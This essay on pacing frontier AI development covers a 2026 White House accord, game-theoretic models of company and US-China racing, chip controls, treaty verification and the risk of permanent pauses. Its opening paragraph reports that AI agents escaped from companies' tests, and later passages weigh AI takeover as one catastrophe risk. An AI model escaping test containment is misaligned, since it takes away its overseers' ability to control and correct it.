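These decisions contradict the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but they put the companies at less of a disadvantage than the slowdowns that advocates of pacing want would. In Gan's contest, finishing six weeks late lowers a company's chance of the prize from 33 to 31 percent, while finishing a year late lowers it to 17 percent. The companies also paused after their own agents had escaped from tests, when they had to repair their safeguards anyway. Outsiders can hardly tell whether competitors slowed down in response, because companies seldom publish how much compute they use for training.

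On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method.

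The Accord does not mention how fast companies develop AI. It could still make them safer, for example if auditors persuaded them to spend more on safety. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies respond by putting three-quarters of their compute into capability research. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4 percent.

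The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so a company that slowed down could not use them to prove to competitors that it had. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for stopping first requires such proof.

Companies might also break competition law if they agreed on a pace among themselves. Gan cites lawyers who think even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Governments could remove that obstacle by setting the rule themselves. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI.

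### How long one country can wait

A US rule would bind the companies that now lead, but not their Chinese competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train models on the outputs of US models, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would soon run out of things to copy if the US stopped.

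Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the catch-up time as

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If δ is 13 percent and copying initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own work, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months after the leader halts. Nobody has measured how much copying contributes. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his formula explains the one-year figure without confirming it.

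In one model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if the US and its rival race. It falls to 29 percent if the US alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for that long. An agreement therefore adds little to a one-year pause. It matters for longer pauses, because the US would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

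All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes the takeoff period, for instance because its AI can defend against other countries' systems. If China's program instead remained dangerous until it had also completed that period, the chance of catastrophe after a joint 24-month pause would still be 79 percent. Because Gan assumes that China learns about safety half as fast as the US, an agreement would then have to improve Chinese safety research as well as delay development.

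The kind of slowdown matters too. A cap on monthly hazard or a lag on the models used for research can lower the risk from US companies but raise the global risk. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Requiring companies to devote minimum shares of compute to safety and to customers spreads the delay more evenly over time.

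IFP also estimates the US lead at about eight months and says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by a similar amount. A pause would give defenders more time before the next level of capability appeared, but it would not withdraw the open-weight models already released, and abilities that US companies had already built would continue to spread.

Chip controls could lengthen the lead. The US and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but IFP estimates that American developers have only about ten times as much to use as Chinese developers. Chinese companies get the rest of their chips through approved sales, smuggling, front companies that order from foreign factories, and rented cloud services. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of IFP's report, on advanced Nvidia chips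 in Thailand.

Tighter controls could raise the US advantage above 100-fold and add several months to its lead. Preventing distillation might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate. The lead could exceed two years if all of these policies, which IFP recommends, work. Better controls would make a unilateral slowdown safer, but they might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate a joint one.

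China could erase the US lead much faster through theft than through research. US companies cannot yet stop a capable government from stealing a model's weights. The AI Futures Project warns that if these companies race to superhuman AI, China may have it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the US further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. The group adds that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that China might adopt similar rules because it also wants to avoid a catastrophe.

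### Racing to win

People who want the US to race usually argue that AI at least as good as the best humans is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that the rival is already racing or probably will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out these four claims but reject the conclusion that the US should race.

If all four are true, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 units if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

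Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner of the race is also in danger. Its AI might take over, or a small group might seize control of the AI and use it to rule. A rival that expected to be dominated might start a war first. Very rapid change could break institutions or gradually move power from people to machines. They argue that these five dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. If each had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent. They also question whether the first country to build such AI could dominate the rest, and think racing makes a rival more likely to race.

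The dangers can change the countries' incentives. Suppose a country gets only 2 units from racing alone and 1 if both race. Holding back is then the better choice as long as the rival is less than 50 percent likely to race. Diplomacy can therefore succeed by reassuring each country that the other is unlikely to race.

Fear of losing, by contrast, favors racing. If being dominated counts as −10 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only when the chance that the rival races is below about 8 percent. A government that fears permanent subjugation more than an AI catastrophe may therefore race on very weak evidence that its rival will. The administration's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" fits that ranking. Researchers' estimates of the danger will not change the administration's policy unless officials come to believe them.

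### What inspectors can see

An agreement would have to let each side check the other. Chips and data centers are the easiest to check, because advanced chips come from only a few factories and large data centers use enormous amounts of electricity. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centers, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

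Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. IFP describes several technologies that might:

- Meters could record a data center's power use, which differs between training a model and serving customers.
- Secure features inside chips could confirm how the owner used them.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results.
- An AI system could examine secret files, answer only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

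None of these is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. A reliable agreement today would require very intrusive inspections or switching off data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips.

Better algorithms are much harder to detect. A researcher can memorize one, and half of the pretraining innovations that Peter Barnett examined needed no more than eight advanced chips to develop. Plan A would make research public so that nobody gained from a secret discovery, but inspectors could not be sure that every researcher had complied. Small training runs could also take place in ordinary offices. The main protection is that training a frontier model with a secret algorithm usually still requires many chips.

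Hidden data centers would defeat that protection, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite images, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a way to enforce the rules through trade. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. That would put pressure on most of the world but less on China, which makes some of its own chips.

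### How long an agreement can last

Even good inspectors need to find cheating early enough for other countries to respond. Gan models two countries that each gain 1.5 units from a joint pause compared with a race. A country that secretly advances during the pause gains another 0.7 if it isn't caught in time. If it is, both countries return to the race.

In this game, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a country from cheating, because it would lose much more if caught than it hoped to gain. Monitoring at that level initially costs 0.86 units, well below the 1.5 that each country gains. But compute continues to grow during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster, and inspectors must detect it sooner. The table shows how the cost of monitoring rises.

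| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 | only just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | no |

Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the price prevents any agreement. If both countries agree to do the same level of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months. Plan A's full pause is supposed to last five years. On these numbers, it would need either far cheaper monitoring or a limit on chip production, which would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

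Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, so the dates matter less than the mechanism. A nervous government might also want much more monitoring than deterrence requires, because a country that did cheat under the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would cost 5.2 units at the start, over three times what either country gains from the pause.

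On the other hand, being overtaken may matter less than it does in the game. In the underlying model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the frozen frontier, but the US still completes the takeoff period first after it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons, and if cheating is reasonably safe for the country doing it. If a country advancing alone ran a risk of more than 34 percent, instead of the assumed 20 percent, cheating would be worth less than complying and the agreement would need no deterrence.

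In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios. The dialogue is not about a pause, but IFP wants the US to use it to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify an agreement. This would be useful even if neither government currently wants to slow down, since inspection methods may take longer to develop than the political will to use them.

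### Whether restraint has worked before

Mechanize's founders believe that technologies arrive more or less regardless of what people choose. Grace's examples of restraint, such as the decades without trials of strep A vaccines, show that a useful technology can be delayed for a long time even when it is feasible. Those trials eventually resumed, which fits Mechanize's view. But someone who wants to delay AI by five years only needs to change when it arrives, and a 30-year delay is much longer than that.

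Competition makes AI harder to compare with the strep vaccine, because no country expected that vaccine to give it world dominance. Gan points to cases in which rivals cooperated. The US and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and most have pledged to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement. In each case, the parties could check whether others were complying with important terms. IFP adds that the US ran a research program, Project Vela, to verify that the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

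These agreements show that hostile governments can restrain themselves when they share a danger and can watch each other. They are weaker evidence that governments would give up a technology that they had not yet built and that might decide the balance of power. The two superpowers already had large arsenals when they agreed to limit them, so each knew roughly what it was giving up. Arms control has also been rare. One explanation Gan cites is that the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. AI companies would similarly worry about inspectors learning their training methods.

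Mechanize's claim is therefore most plausible for a technology that is cheap, hard to detect and valuable to whoever gets it first. Frontier AI is valuable in that way, but for now it is neither cheap nor easy to hide.

### Pauses that never end, and who would control them

Some opponents fear that a pause strong enough to survive competition might become permanent or give someone too much power. Gan's results suggest that a voluntary agreement between rivals is unlikely to be permanent, since it fails as soon as either country would rather leave. The danger is greater if enforcement becomes so effective that nobody can leave.

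A long pause would probably need increasingly strict enforcement. If the compute required for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 chips in five years and a single chip in a little over eight. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centers would eventually have to monitor ordinary offices. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, especially if it also restricted research, but policing research is also intrusive. Either kind of monitoring could grow into the surveillance system that Bostrom fears.

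In competition policy, too, improving safety can conflict with preventing concentrated power. In Gan's model, companies race less when there are fewer of them, and a single company, with no rival to beat, would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar arrangement, a joint project in which the US and its allies would carry out all frontier training runs. This would end the race among Western companies, but whoever ran the project would control the most powerful AI without a close competitor.

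Advocates of racing want their country to win an advantage that nobody could challenge, which would concentrate power more than most proposals for pacing would. Someone whose main fear is concentrated power therefore has reason to oppose both a race for dominance and a single project with weak oversight.

Publishing all capability research would spread power more widely and, in Gan's model, end the race between companies. But foreign rivals would also learn everything, so the AI Futures Project favours full openness mainly as part of an international agreement.

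Countries could guard against a permanent pause by having the agreement expire unless they renewed it at regular reviews. Each review would also give them a chance to leave, and companies that expected the pause to end would have reason to build up an overhang.
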